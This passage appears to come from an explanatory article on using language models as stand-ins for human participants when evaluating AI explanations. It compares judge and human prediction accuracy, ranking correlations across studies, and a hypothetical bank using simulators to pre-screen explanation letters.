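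| | Weaker judge, without | Weaker judge, with | Stronger judge, without | Stronger judge, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 56.6% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct, of those attempted | 84.3% | 88.2% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Correct, of all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% | 66.0% | 80.9% |

The explanations mostly made the judges more willing to answer. If the judges had tossed a coin instead of declining, the weaker judge's accuracy would have risen from 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. The stronger judge's would have risen from 78% to 85%, a gain of 7 points instead of 15.

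Applying the same correction to all of GPT-4's explanations reduces the average gains from about 30 and 17 points to about 15 and 9. These figures are approximate because a few entries in the published tables list more correct answers than attempts, which is impossible. The correction also assumes that the judges would have done no better than chance on the questions they declined. They might have done better, which would make their gains even smaller. The stronger judge may therefore have benefited somewhat more than people did, but the difference is much smaller than in the headline figures.

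Language-model judges and people made the same prediction 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. Those figures match the breakdown for the weaker judge. The stronger judge agreed with people only about 57% of the time, both with and without explanations, so the more capable model was not a better substitute for a human participant.

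### How the wording of the changed question matters

The next table compares people with the stronger judge on GPT-4's explanations. The judge's gains are averages over two kinds of explanation, without the correction for declining.

| Changed question | People, without | People, with | People's gain (points) | Stronger judge's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts added | 76% | 82% | 6 | 1 |
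| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | 4 | 20 |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | 4 | 22 |
| "All" or similar word changed | 82% | 84% | 2 | 22 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 1 | 17 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 | 19 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 | 20 |

The way a question is changed has a large effect on how hard it is to predict the model's answer. The model repeated its original answer on about 65% of the questions with added facts, but on only about half of those that language models wrote. Always predicting the original answer would therefore work much better on the first kind. The judges often predicted that the answer would stay the same, though explanations generally made them do so less.

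People's measured gain from explanations was largest on questions with added facts, where the stronger judge gained least. The judge already attempted about 96% of these questions without an explanation, which left little room for change. The human gains are too uncertain to rank, since each comes from 100 answers per round and has an interval of more than 10 points either side. But a researcher who used only this judge would have concluded that explanations hardly matter for these questions, and the human results don't support that conclusion.

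Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. Some found a criterion in the explanation and applied it. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Others changed a correct prediction because a persuasive detail distracted them. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

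### Rankings from newer models

Kenny and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far. They adapted five published studies of people and gave them to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They compared each model's ranking of the explanations with the human ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged 0.65 overall, and the models' averages ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 4.8 (0.61) did no better than the much older GPT-4o (0.62).

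Only one of the five studies, the one on learning, asked people to predict a system's output. After a training phase, they predicted the results of a blood alcohol formula for new cases. They scored 63.6% if the training had shown what would have changed each result, 61.4% if it had given causal explanations and 59.0% if it had done neither. Because the 14 language models probably knew the formula, they were tested on an invented dataset instead, and eight of them reproduced this order exactly. The other four studies measured whether explanations helped people to improve a model or use an AI's advice, and whether explanations made people willing to follow a recommendation or see a film.

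Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. Three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of those correlate positively with the human one, so a positive result for a single model means little. The published intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human ranking, although differences of about 2 points between groups of people could easily be due to chance. The models matched people least well in the study of willingness to follow advice and in the one on improving a model, where two Claude models had correlations of −0.5. In a text version of the study on using AI advice, the models were so accurate without help that Kenny and colleagues left that version out of their main analysis.

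Running a simulator more times makes its ranking more repeatable but no more like people's. With 100 repetitions, models recovered about 93% of the pairwise comparisons in their own full ranking, and with 300 they recovered about 97%.

Two automated tests can also disagree with each other. In their later study, Hong and Roth trained a small model to copy another model's answers, with or without that model's explanations. Both this test and the one with judges favoured written reasoning, but their results were weakly or negatively related for feature attributions put into fixed templates. Hong and Roth say it is an open question how closely simulators match people.

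### Using simulators before testing people

Simulators are useful now for checking whether an explanation contains usable information and for choosing which explanations to test on people. They can also improve the human study. In the task on faulty training data, Chen, Johnson and colleagues found that agents did poorly when each question contained only a few records, so they showed people a chart of 1,000 records instead.

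Suppose a bank has written 20 versions of a letter explaining its loan decisions. It could have several language models predict those decisions with each version and without a letter, and require an answer every time. It should also test a letter that reveals the decision without explaining it. If that letter gets the best predictions, the test is rewarding letters that leak the answer. Using an invented lending rule would stop the language models from relying on what they already know about banks.

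The bank could not learn from the simulators how many applicants would misread a letter, become overconfident or stop reading halfway. It would need to test the most promising letters on applicants. It would also need to test at least one letter that the simulators ranked low, in case applicants understand it.
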